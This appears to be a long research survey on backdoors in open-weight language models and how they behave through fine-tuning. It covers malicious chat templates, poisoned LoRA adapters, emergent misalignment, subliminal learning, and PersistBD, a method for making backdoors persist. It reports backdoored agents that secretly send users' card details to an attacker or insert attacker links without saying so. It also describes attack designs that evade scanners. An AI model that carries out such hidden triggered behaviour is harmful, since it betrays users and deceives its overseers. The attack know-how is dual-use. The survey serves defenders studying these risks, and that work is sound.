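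Zhan and colleagues assume an attacker who knows at least what kind of task the model will be used for. *Patronus* (2025), a work on defending pretrained language models, assumes an attacker who doesn't know this and wants a backdoor that survives fine-tuning on victims' private data and fires whatever the task. The backdoored model must also score well on standard benchmarks, because users check those. Not knowing the task limits what the attacker can use a backdoor to do. For example, a supplier can hardly plan to make a model recommend a particular drug when customers may use it to sort invoices.

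The supplier has to guess which fine-tuning settings the developer will use, and a wrong guess can ruin an attack. In Sha and colleagues' tests, this happened to the image-encoder attack that assumed a frozen encoder. Guessing is easier when developers follow published recipes. LoRA also makes it easier in one respect, because the supplier knows in advance that its own weights won't change.

**The deployment.** FloatDoor requires the supplier to target a specific platform, which it might guess from what the large cloud companies offer. For the template attack described below, the supplier needs only some idea of what users are likely to type.

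These assumptions affect how a success rate should be interpreted. An ASR of 99 per cent for an attacker who knew the dataset and the learning rate is weak evidence that the attack would work against a hospital the attacker has never heard of. A rate of 60 per cent would be more worrying if the attacker knew only that the model was for medical use.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) borrows security games from cryptography, which are mathematical contests between an attacker and a defender. Its games leave out attackers with a partial view of the model, so they don't cover a hostile supplier after release, who knows θ₀ but not Δ.

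### What comes with the weights

When the hospital "downloads a model", it usually gets more than the weights, which take up nearly all the space. The tokenizer is the table and rules that split text into tokens and give each token its number, so a supplier who tampered with it could give the model different input from what the user typed. The chat template is a short program that turns a conversation into the single stream of text the model receives, with markers for who wrote what. Some models load only with the supplier's own code, which can copy training data directly while it runs. The hospital may also get an adapter, either from the supplier or from somebody else. This is a separate file containing the small set of added weights that LoRA produces.

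Of the items in this list, fine-tuning ordinarily changes only the weights. Gradients are not computed for the code or the template, so training cannot weaken anything the supplier put there.

The file format determines whether the parts travel together. In GGUF, a common format for running compressed models, the weights, tokenizer settings and template are all in one file. Models in the safetensors format keep the template in a separate text file (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). An attacker can also append a program after the weights in a GGUF file, in a section that the software loading the model never reads. The safetensors loader rejects files with data appended this way.

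Safe formats and malware scanners do not reveal how a model will behave. Researchers have had some success detecting hidden conditional behaviours in adapters, so *Model-as-a-Trojan* goes too far, at least for adapters, when it asserts that nothing could detect them. It argues that such a behaviour looks like any other ability in the weights until its condition arises.

### Backdoors in the chat template

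In a study first published in February 2026, Fogel and colleagues describe an attacker who downloads a benign GGUF model, changes its template and uploads the result under a plausible name. The attacker doesn't change the weights, see anyone's training data or have access to the victim's computers.

Let *T*(*m*) be the text that the honest template makes from a conversation *m*. The altered template *T*′ looks for a trigger τ in the user's latest message and, if it is there, puts a hidden instruction π in front:

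$$T'(m)=\begin{cases}\pi \text{ followed by } T(m) & \text{if the latest user message contains } \tau,\\ T(m) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The addition takes fewer than ten lines in a program that may run to hundreds. The model treats π as an instruction from the operator, which it has learned to put above the user's instructions, and the user never sees π. Without the trigger, *T*′(*m*) and *T*(*m*) are identical, so no amount of testing without the trigger could reveal the backdoor. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, usually changes ordinary behaviour a little.

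The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Each model answered 500 questions under each of four conditions, pairing the honest or the altered template with the trigger phrase present or absent, to check that neither the phrase nor the template had an effect alone. In one test the hidden instruction was to give plausible wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6 to 14.8 per cent when the trigger and the altered template were combined, and changed by less than two points on average in the other conditions. The wrong answers were fluent and close enough to the truth that a reader who didn't know the answer would have had little reason to doubt them.

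In another test, the models were instructed to insert a web address chosen by the attacker. No model did so in the three harmless conditions. With the backdoor active, the average success rate was 90 per cent for a visible address, 81 per cent for one hidden in the formatting code and 67 per cent for an encoded one. The paper's headline figure of more than 80 per cent therefore fits only the first two variants. The researchers repeated the tests on three of the models in four different programs for running models, and the rates differed by less than five per cent on average, as expected, because each program gives the model the same altered text.

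Results for agents varied more. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the backdoor got Mistral-8B to carry out the attacker's task in 60.9 per cent of cases and GPT-OSS-20B in 68.9 per cent, but Qwen3-8B in only 19.2 per cent. Fogel and colleagues attribute Qwen3-8B's lower rate to its long reasoning, in which it often ran out of space or addressed only the user's task, rather than to refusals. On a second benchmark, the rate for Mistral-8B was 83 per cent. One defence cut that to 36.2 per cent, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks. The standard defences look for malicious text in web pages, emails and tool results, but the template adds its instruction before any of that arrives.

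They also ran two demonstrations with real agent software. In all four triggered trials, a shopping agent sent the customer's card details to the attacker and then completed the purchase as usual. A coding agent, asked to prepare an application for release, added a link to the attacker's script without mentioning it. These trials show that such attacks can happen, but there were too few to estimate how often.

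Hugging Face's automatic scans passed the altered files, which contained no conventional malware. The researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face and the developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix by publication. As of April 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million GGUF files, but they contained only 3,130 distinct templates, few enough for people to read.

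None of these experiments included fine-tuning, and GGUF files are mostly for running models, not training them. But if a developer like the hospital takes its template from the download along with the weights, and ships that template with the fine-tuned model, it ships the backdoor too. If the trigger appeared in the training messages, the template would add the hidden instruction to those examples, and the staff's honest replies would train the model to ignore it. Fine-tuning would not provide this protection against a trigger that staff and patients had never written.

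A developer can compare the template with the one the original supplier published. Fogel and colleagues released a tool for this, but warn that many organisations customise their templates for good reasons, so a difference is weak evidence of tampering. The comparison also works only against a re-uploader, because a malicious supplier would publish the altered template as the official one.

Attackers have used this method outside the laboratory. Düzgün scanned about 3.27 million public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In the larger of the two campaigns, the attacker uploaded the models first and made their templates malicious later. A re-uploader who keeps control of the repository can therefore pass an inspection on the day of release and change the files afterwards, which affects at least the developers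 who download again.

### Backdoored adapters

LoRA was meant to reduce the resources needed for fine-tuning, but it also reduced those needed for attacks. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) describes an adapter for a drug-discovery assistant that copies proprietary data to an outside address before it answers. The adapter is a 35 MB file, made with one graphics processor and 270 training examples. The weights of a 31-billion-parameter model, at two bytes each, take up about 62 GB, roughly 1,800 times as much.

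A hospital might download such an adapter, advertised as improving medical vocabulary, and add it to a base model it trusts. Or it might download a complete model that already has one merged into it. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada used LoRA to put a backdoor into five open-weight models with different architectures, and all five still behaved normally outside the chosen context.

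If the hospital adds a stranger's adapter and then trains its own LoRA on top, each affected table of weights becomes

$$W = W_0 + B_sA_s + B_hA_h,$$

where *s* marks the stranger's adapter and *h* the hospital's. Training moves only *B*<sub>h</sub> and *A*<sub>h</sub>. The stranger's contribution stays in the sum, exactly as it arrived. The hospital's own term could in principle learn to cancel it, but messages without the trigger give it little reason to. Merging the tables into one changes where the numbers are stored and nothing about how the model behaves.

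Several attacks exploit this. *When LoRA Betrays* reports a 99.8 per cent attack success rate for adapters that make an image-generating model draw a picture the attacker chose when the prompt contains a trigger word. A common weakness of adapter backdoors is that they activate by accident. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* reports 50 to 70 per cent fewer false triggers than earlier methods, across six models. That attack does not need the honest adapter's training data, so a re-uploader could apply it to adapters other people have published.

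In November 2026 the security firm CrowdStrike published *Hidden in the Weights* (2026), which presents a two-stage method for detecting models with LoRA backdoors before anyone deploys them. An academic paper from earlier that year, *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), notes that many people now use others' adapters instead of training their own, so the adapter file is often what needs inspecting. Without running the model, its method computes simple statistics of the adapter's weights, such as how far a few directions dominate the change the adapter makes to the model, and flags adapters that look unusual. On 500 adapters it was right 97 per cent of the time, with fewer than 2 per cent false alarms. At that rate a scan of 10,000 honest adapters could still flag nearly 200, and an attacker who knew the statistics could try to make a backdoored adapter resemble an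 honest one.

An adapter is a separate object, so a defender can compare it with thousands of others. Even after the adapter is merged into the model, anyone who has the honest original weights *W*₀ can subtract them from the merged weights *W*₁ to recover it, since *W*₁ − *W*₀ = *BA*. This is impossible when the supplier is hostile, because no honest *W*₀ was ever published.

### Which beliefs each attacker threatens

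Even when an attacker poisons the data, the model's behaviour changes only as the data direct, as the hospital believed. But this does not mean, as the hospital concluded, that staff can vouch for the fine-tuning by reading a good sample. If 500 of half a million messages are bad, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them about 37 per cent of the time, and when the sample does include one, a reader still has to notice that it is odd. The poisoner can also threaten privacy, by teaching the model to reveal other contributors' data, and can make the base model's safety results out of date.

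The malicious customer threatens only the belief that safety results still hold, which the company running the service relies on. A dishonest training service threatens both that belief and the belief about the data, since it can add examples the hospital never chose. The belief that local training keeps data private doesn't apply here, because the hospital has already handed over its records.

The main obstacle for an attacker who poisons an honest supplier's pretraining data is that the backdoor may fade during fine-tuning, as the developer hopes. If it persists, the supplier's safety results are also misleading, because the supplier tested the model without knowing the trigger.

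Fine-tuning cannot remove an attack by a re-uploader who changes only the template, because training does not change the template. The published safety results then describe a different package from the one the hospital downloaded. A re-uploader who also retrains the weights can attempt any attack that a supplier can.

A hostile supplier threatens all four beliefs. It can prepare the weights so that fine-tuning on harmless data changes the model in ways the data don't justify, or plant a backdoor that survives fine-tuning. It can shape the weights to retain the hospital's records in a form the supplier can extract. It can also release a model that passes every safety test but begins to misbehave after the hospital fine-tunes it.

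## Is fine-tuning predictable when the supplier is honest?

Fine-tuning an honest model on harmless data often weakens its refusals, and training on one narrow subject can change how the model behaves on others. The effect of a hostile supplier's attack is therefore how much worse its model turns out than an honest one would after the same training.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models trained to refuse harmful requests, Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, for one epoch on public collections of ordinary instructions and answers. They then gave each model 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5.

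After training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5 to 31.8 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3 to 16.1 per cent for Llama. Dolly, a similar dataset, raised it from 4.5 to 23.9 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.6 to 12.1 per cent for Llama. Training on just ten openly harmful examples had a much larger effect, raising GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent. But the Llama runs on harmless data used the officially recommended settings, so a careful developer could have got the same result. Adding 500 examples of safe behaviour to Alpaca reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate only to 19.7 per cent, and adding 1,000 did no better.

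Gloaguen and colleagues also fine-tuned unaltered Llama-3.2 models as a baseline for their attack. Each run took 2,000 steps of 32 examples. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful, measured with the harmful questions and judge from Qi and colleagues.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 4.4 | 13.9 |
| AlpacaGPT4 (general) | 11.0 | 10.6 |
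| CodeAlpaca (programming) | 42.7 | 32.6 |
| OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) | 24.2 | 19.8 |
| PubMedQA (medicine) | 22.5 | 8.8 |

Fine-tuning on PubMedQA, a medical dataset, made the larger model five times as likely to give a harmful answer and the smaller one about a third less likely. A hospital that read every example in the dataset could not have predicted whether harmful answers would become more or less likely.

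In the largest study so far, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The effect depended heavily on the type of training data. With LoRA and 1,600 examples, Alpaca weakened refusals in all 21 runs on the seven main models, Dolly in 18 and Code-Alpaca in 15. School mathematics problems and medical exam questions mostly left refusals intact, although the mathematics raised compliance by 23 to 35 points in one model, OLMo-2-13B. Llama-3.1-8B explained how to rob a bank after training on Alpaca, but still refused after training on the mathematics problems.

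Narrow, exam-like data may not be safe. Cao and colleagues tested such data only with LoRA, and full fine-tuning did more damage than LoRA wherever they compared the two. Gloaguen and colleagues trained all the weights for ten times as many steps, and their mathematics data weakened refusals. A hospital's free-form replies to patients are also probably closer to Alpaca than to an exam. Among the published medical models in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, only UltraMedical became safer, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe became less safe.

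Chance also affects the outcome. Cao and colleagues repeated each run with three random seeds, which are the starting numbers for a program's random choices. Runs with the same model, data and settings differed by a median of 5 points in harmful compliance and by as much as 26. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), from the National Research Council Canada, therefore calls for several rounds of fine-tuning and testing before anyone trusts a safety estimate.

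In a later paper from the same institution, *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuned models sometimes answer safety questions incoherently, that automated judges score such answers unreliably, and that the conclusion can change with the benchmark or the judge. These problems are a good reason to distrust exact percentages, especially from older work. They threaten the main finding less, because Cao and colleagues put incoherent text in its own category and their two judges, from different model families, agreed on 98.7 per cent of the answers from LoRA models. However, no human checked the labels.

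### Why refusals weaken

Qi and colleagues suggested two causes. The model might forget its safety training, or training it to be helpful might pull against training it to be harmless. Cao and colleagues tested the first idea by looking inside the models. On each original model they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and separates harmful requests from harmless ones. They froze the probe, applied it to the fine-tuned versions, and measured how far apart it still placed the two kinds of request:

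$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score on harmful requests} - \text{mean score on harmless requests}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}, \qquad \text{retention} = \frac{d'_{\text{fine-tuned}}}{d'_{\text{original}}}.$$

At the last token of the request, retention stayed between 0.97 and 1.13 in all 138 models, including one that complied with 91.7 per cent of harmful requests. Retention would be well below 1 in a model that no longer distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. It dropped a few tokens after the request, at the end of the chat template, just before the model starts its answer. The median there was 0.38 in models whose refusals had weakened and 0.87 in the others.

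So these models apparently still encode that a request is harmful, but refuse less often. This is evidence against simple forgetting, though a probe shows only that information is present, and Cao and colleagues make no claim about cause. Their probe also did less well on harmful requests from other collections, where median retention at the request fell to 0.84 in the weakened models. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) takes a different approach but similarly argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side that turns recognition into refusal.

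Other researchers have attributed the damage to a few outliers or to harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) examines when training a model to answer harmless questions that it wrongly refuses also makes it answer harmful requests. A hospital could easily include such questions in its training data by accident, because patients ask about overdoses and opioids for good reasons and staff answer them.

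### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 researchers reported that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour began to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several new ones. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time when asked open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of these answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions, and GPT-4.1 gave them about half the time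 after the same training.

In the control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way. Neither did models trained on the same insecure answers when the user had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues infer that the change depends on the intention that seems to lie behind the answers, and not only on their content. The insecure-code models still refused most openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only refusals could miss the problem.

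One explanation is that many kinds of bad behaviour share internal features, so strengthening one of these features for code strengthens it everywhere. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found such a feature, a "toxic persona". The paper also produced the effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects, and subtly wrong answers did slightly more harm than obviously wrong ones. The starting model matters too. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict which questions would get misaligned answers afterwards.

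Studies differ on how common emergent misalignment is. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, including the much newer Qwen3.5-397B. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it with both random seeds, and both of those models had more than 200 billion parameters. They also point out that the original figure of 20 per cent came from eight questions picked because they gave interesting answers. The rate was 6 per cent on the original study's 48 preregistered questions.

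Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment results from overtraining. In five of their seven cases, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill the training was meant to teach. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, because the skill was still improving after misalignment had begun in their runs on a 32-billion-parameter model. The two groups may disagree because they used different models and tests. Either way, a developer can stop in time only with a test that detects the misalignment, and standard tests can miss it.

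In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) diluted the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the data were insecure code. But when the researchers asked for the answer in a format that resembled the code data, a model trained on only 20 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3 per cent of the time. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data were recipes for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were normal recipes for other food. The model behaved well unless a question mentioned fishing or the sea.

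Further training on harmless data reduced the misalignment but did not eliminate it. After 10,000 harmless examples, the insecure-code model still gave misaligned answers 0.41 per cent of the time when the input used the coding format, about ten times its rate without that format. That rate might be tolerable for most purposes, but the model was misbehaving mostly in response to a particular cue, as a backdoored model does, even though nobody had chosen the cue.

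### Subliminal learning

The data that causes emergent misalignment at least has something wrong with it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) showed in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that a trait can also pass through data in which a reader would find no sign of it. They instructed a "teacher", GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the rest. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

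Misalignment passed to the student in the same way. When the teacher had been made misaligned by training on insecure code, about 10 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, compared with under 1 per cent for the controls, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. When the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, the researchers kept only correct solutions that another model classified as harmless, discarding 56 per cent. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8 per cent of the time.

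The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Let both start from θ₀, and let the teacher take a small training step Δ<sub>T</sub> towards some trait. The student then takes one step to imitate the teacher's outputs on unrelated inputs. If *J* describes how those outputs change with the weights at θ₀, and the student minimises half the squared difference from the teacher's outputs, its step is approximately

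$$\Delta_S \approx \eta\, J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T \approx \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

The student therefore moves at least partly in the teacher's direction, whatever the inputs are about, unless the product is zero. A student that started from a different point would have a different *J*, and the argument would fail. Cloud and colleagues prove a general version of this, but only for a single small step, so their proof doesn't show how much of a trait survives thousands of steps on sampled text.

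Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that subliminal learning is fragile. In open models, the effect grew and then shrank as they widened the LoRA tables, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. A Qwen model trained on numbers generated by a wolf-favouring model mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9 per cent when there was none. The rate for the original Qwen model was 8.9 per cent. They did not find the effect in Llama 3.1.

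I think the title is too strong, because Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier, and their theorem does not depend on LoRA. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-4.1 results have the same explanation. Many developers use LoRA in any case. For a hospital, checking the base model is more useful. KMed-31B was trained on answers written by Kimi-K3 but started from Gemma, so on this evidence it is unlikely to have picked up hidden traits that way. A developer has less protection if the supplier's own model writes the training examples.

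### Telling sabotage from bad luck

Even with an honest supplier, therefore, the hospital's staff can read the messages and still not know what training on them will do, because the result also depends on the base model, the settings and the random seed. In this sense, the belief that behaviour changes only as the data direct is false. The belief that the base model's safety results still hold after fine-tuning is more clearly false. Llama-3.2-3B's 4.4 per cent was a correct measurement, but it was little guide to the same model's behaviour after training on programming exercises. The hospital has to test again after fine-tuning, and some of its test questions should resemble its training data, because conditional misalignment appears on such questions.

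Suppose it does, and finds that refusals have weakened. How much should it suspect the supplier? By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{hostile}\mid\text{result})}{P(\text{honest}\mid\text{result})} = \frac{P(\text{hostile})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{hostile})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{honest})}.$$

In the experiments by Cao and colleagues, fine-tuning raised harmful compliance by 10 points or more in 61 per cent of models from honest suppliers. Even if models from hostile suppliers always showed such a rise, seeing one would multiply the odds that a supplier is hostile by only 1/0.61, or about 1.6. Odds of one in a thousand would become 1.6 in a thousand. The 61 per cent depends on the datasets they chose. A very large rise, or a rise after fine-tuning on data that usually do no harm, would be stronger evidence.

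Gloaguen and colleagues could separate the effect of their attack from the ordinary damage from fine-tuning because they had an honest copy of each model to fine-tune alongside the attacked one. The hospital has no such copy if the supplier is hostile. It could fine-tune another company's model on the same messages, but honest models differ too much for that comparison to give a clear answer. Among the LoRA runs in which refusals weakened, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 34 to 59 per cent of harmful requests and Qwen3-32B with 13 to 22 per cent.

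Finding a trigger would not prove that the supplier was dishonest. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from "safety alignment drift", which needs no trigger. But the fish recipes produced a conditional behaviour by dilution alone, so an honest supplier whose data contained a few bad examples could release a model with something very like a backdoor.

Specific content is better evidence of tampering than weakened refusals are. One attack by Gloaguen and colleagues makes a model mention a particular company, and the name appeared in at most 0.1 per cent of the honest controls' answers after fine-tuning. A hospital whose model kept recommending one firm's product, with nothing in the messages to explain it, would have good reason to suspect the supplier. A supplier who wanted to avoid suspicion would do better to weaken refusals. The attacked 3B model gave harmful answers 55.5 per cent of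 the time after fine-tuning on AlpacaGPT4, not far above the 42.7 per cent for its honest counterpart after CodeAlpaca.

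## Does clean fine-tuning remove a backdoor that is already there?

Clean fine-tuning usually weakens a backdoor but often leaves part of it working. In published experiments, the surviving share ranges from none to nearly all, and a supplier can increase it greatly by preparing the model to keep its backdoor through fine-tuning. Researchers call a backdoor's survival "persistence". Some measure it by dividing the attack success rate (ASR) after the developer's training by the ASR at release. This ratio can mislead because a backdoor that works only half the time has a persistence of 100 per cent if fine-tuning leaves its ASR unchanged.

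### Earlier work on language models

Kurita, Michel and Neubig extended the question to language models in 2020 in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pretrained Models*. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) classify their attack as one that changes a model's weights directly, rather than only adding poisoned examples to its training data.

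The first attacks on pretrained language models required the attacker to know the developer's task. BadPre, published by Chen and colleagues in 2021, removed that requirement. They inserted trigger words into some pretraining sentences and replaced the correct answers with random words. The model learned to produce bad representations of any sentence containing a trigger, and models later built on it would inherit them. Chen and colleagues tested ten kinds of task and reported that the trigger lowered performance by up to 100 per cent, while the models worked normally without it.

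Because the attack is so general, the attacker can spoil an answer but cannot choose what replaces it. Chen and colleagues also reasoned that the backdoor would survive fine-tuning because the developer has no triggered examples to check the model with. Later experiments show that training can weaken a backdoor even without such examples.

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, tested training meant to improve a model's behaviour, not just its performance on a task. Their models wrote code with security holes when the trigger was present. According to Zhan and colleagues' summary, this behaviour persisted through RL that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers. In one configuration, the models inserted holes slightly more often after the training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be noise or a side effect of improved ability.

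### A backdoor in a coding agent

Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through SFT and then RL in three open coding models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The models worked as agents that read a software project, edit its files and run commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent upload a credentials file to the attacker's server when it read a trigger comment in the code. An attacker could place such a comment in any project the agent might open, without access to the developer's systems.

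To plant the backdoor, the researchers trained each model on 2,345 pairs of work sessions. One session in each pair contained the comment, followed by the upload command. The other was the same session without the comment, followed by the agent's normal next step. This contrast teaches the model to issue the upload command only when the trigger comment is present.

Acting as the developer, they then ran 3,000 steps of SFT on 5,000 successful sessions and 150 steps of RL on other programming tasks. None of the tasks in the SFT data had appeared in the attacker's data. At each stage, they gave the model 100 sessions containing the trigger and counted the attack as successful only if the model issued the actual upload command. The table gives the ASR in per cent.

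| Model | At release | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7B | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30B | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor happened during SFT, and what remained survived RL. This is partly because the RL reward gave full credit for fixing the software problem and partial credit for a patch close to the correct one, but did not penalise leaks. The trigger never appeared during RL anyway, so the model was never penalised for responding to it. The learning rate was also 100 times lower than in SFT, so the weights probably changed much less.

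*Malice in Agentland* reports the same pattern in simulated customer service. Three rounds of RL on 200 clean tasks raised a backdoored agent's task completion rate from 35.4 to 45.3 per cent, while the attack success rate barely changed, from 99.7 to 99.6 per cent. A developer who tracked only task completion would have concluded that training was going well.

In one of Zhan and colleagues' tests, RL seemed to strengthen the backdoor. When they put the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, the 30B model's attack success rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent after RL. With only 100 sessions, the difference could easily be chance, and they leave open whether the increase would recur.

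More SFT lowered the ASR, and the drop was much larger with new data. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 sessions lowered the 7B model's ASR only from 20 to 17 per cent. The researchers then continued training in two ways from a point near the end of that run. With the old data, the ASR stayed at 16 per cent for 800 steps. With 4,871 sessions the model had never seen, it fell to 2 per cent after 3,100 steps. These results are not directly comparable, because the second continuation ran longer and its sessions were failed attempts at the tasks. Still, old data could plausibly stop working because once a model has nearly memorised its examples, the loss on them is close to zero, and so is the gradient that moves the weights.

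### Why clean data affect a behaviour they never show

Fine-tuning on examples without the trigger can weaken a backdoor because the model uses many of the same weights for triggered and ordinary inputs. Zhan and colleagues work out the effect of a single training step.

Let *L*<sub>bd</sub> be the backdoor loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the malicious response when the trigger is present. It is low when the backdoor is strong. Let *L*<sub>cl</sub> be the developer's loss on clean data, and let *G*<sub>bd</sub> and *G*<sub>cl</sub> be the gradients of the two losses at the released weights θ₀. The developer's first step moves the weights by −η*G*<sub>cl</sub>, to θ₁. For such a small movement, the backdoor loss changes by about *G*<sub>bd</sub> times the movement, so

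$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_1) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0) - \eta\,G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}.$$

The inner product *G*<sub>bd</sub>·*G*<sub>cl</sub> multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and sums the products. It is negative when weight changes that help with the clean data tend to weaken the backdoor, and positive when they tend to strengthen it.

A toy model has two weights, a backdoor loss of 0.10 and *G*<sub>bd</sub> = (2, −1), and is fine-tuned with a learning rate of 0.01. The table shows the effect of one step with each of three sets of clean data. The last column is the probability of the malicious response, which is *e* to the power of minus the new backdoor loss.

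| Clean gradient | Inner product | New backdoor loss | Probability of malicious response |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 3) | −5 | 0.15 | 86% |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 0.10 | 90% |
| (3, 1) | 5 | 0.05 | 95% |

The model starts at 90 per cent in every row. In the last row, the developer strengthens the backdoor by training on data unrelated to it. The inactive neurons in *Fine-Pruning* resemble the case in the middle row, because their gradient on clean data is zero and so adds nothing to the inner product.

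Zhan and colleagues draw two measures from the formula. Strength depends on the backdoor loss at release, and compatibility is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient:

$$S = -\log\big(L_{\text{bd}}(\theta_0)+\epsilon\big), \qquad C = \frac{G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert},$$

where ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. In the first row of the toy example, *C* is −5/√5, or about −2.2.

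The one-step formula shows directly why compatibility matters, but it understates the importance of strength. A lower starting loss looks like a small head start that a few hundred bad steps would cancel. To see why it counts for more, suppose that the malicious response is a single token, and let *m* be its lead in score over all the alternatives together. The model then produces it with probability

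$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}.$$

A backdoor with a lead of 3 has a probability of 95 per cent, and one with a lead of 10 has a probability of 99.995 per cent. A model that always picks its most probable token would show an ASR of 100 per cent in both cases. If clean training then lowers both leads by 8, the weaker backdoor drops to −5, or 0.7 per cent, and the stronger one to 2, or 88 per cent. Two backdoors with the same ASR at release can therefore differ widely after the same training.

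To test both factors, Zhan and colleagues made many variants of one backdoored model, with different strengths and compatibilities, and fine-tuned each on the same clean data. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, the weakest kept an ASR of 23 per cent and the strongest up to 95 per cent. At two fixed levels of strength, the ASR generally rose with compatibility, though not at every point. The researchers could hold each factor only roughly constant while they varied the other, so these tests do not separate the two effects.

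The formula is also reliable only near the starting weights. Both gradients change as the weights move, so their initial values may be poor approximations after thousands of steps. The formula also does not cover RL.

### Backdoors built to last

A supplier can use public data to estimate both measures before release. Zhan and colleagues built an attack on this idea, PersistBD, which refines an already backdoored model with a small LoRA adapter. The adapter's training objective has three parts. The first lowers the backdoor loss. The second lowers the clean loss after a small hypothetical step that would strengthen the backdoor, which pushes the gradients of the two losses to align. The third preserves ordinary behaviour. The supplier then merges the adapter into the weights, so the developer receives what looks like a normal model.

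The refinement improved both measures as intended. In the 7B model, strength rose from 10.9 to 14.3, meaning the backdoor loss fell to about a thirtieth of its earlier value. Compatibility rose from −0.079 to +0.016, so the first steps of clean training should now help the backdoor slightly. Compatibility also went from negative to positive in the other two models. The table shows the percentage ASR of the ordinary and refined backdoors after the developer's training.

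| Model | Ordinary, after SFT | Ordinary, after RL | Refined, after SFT | Refined, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7B | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30B | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

After both stages, the refined and the ordinary 7B model each solved 27 of 300 test problems, so the extra persistence did not visibly reduce performance.

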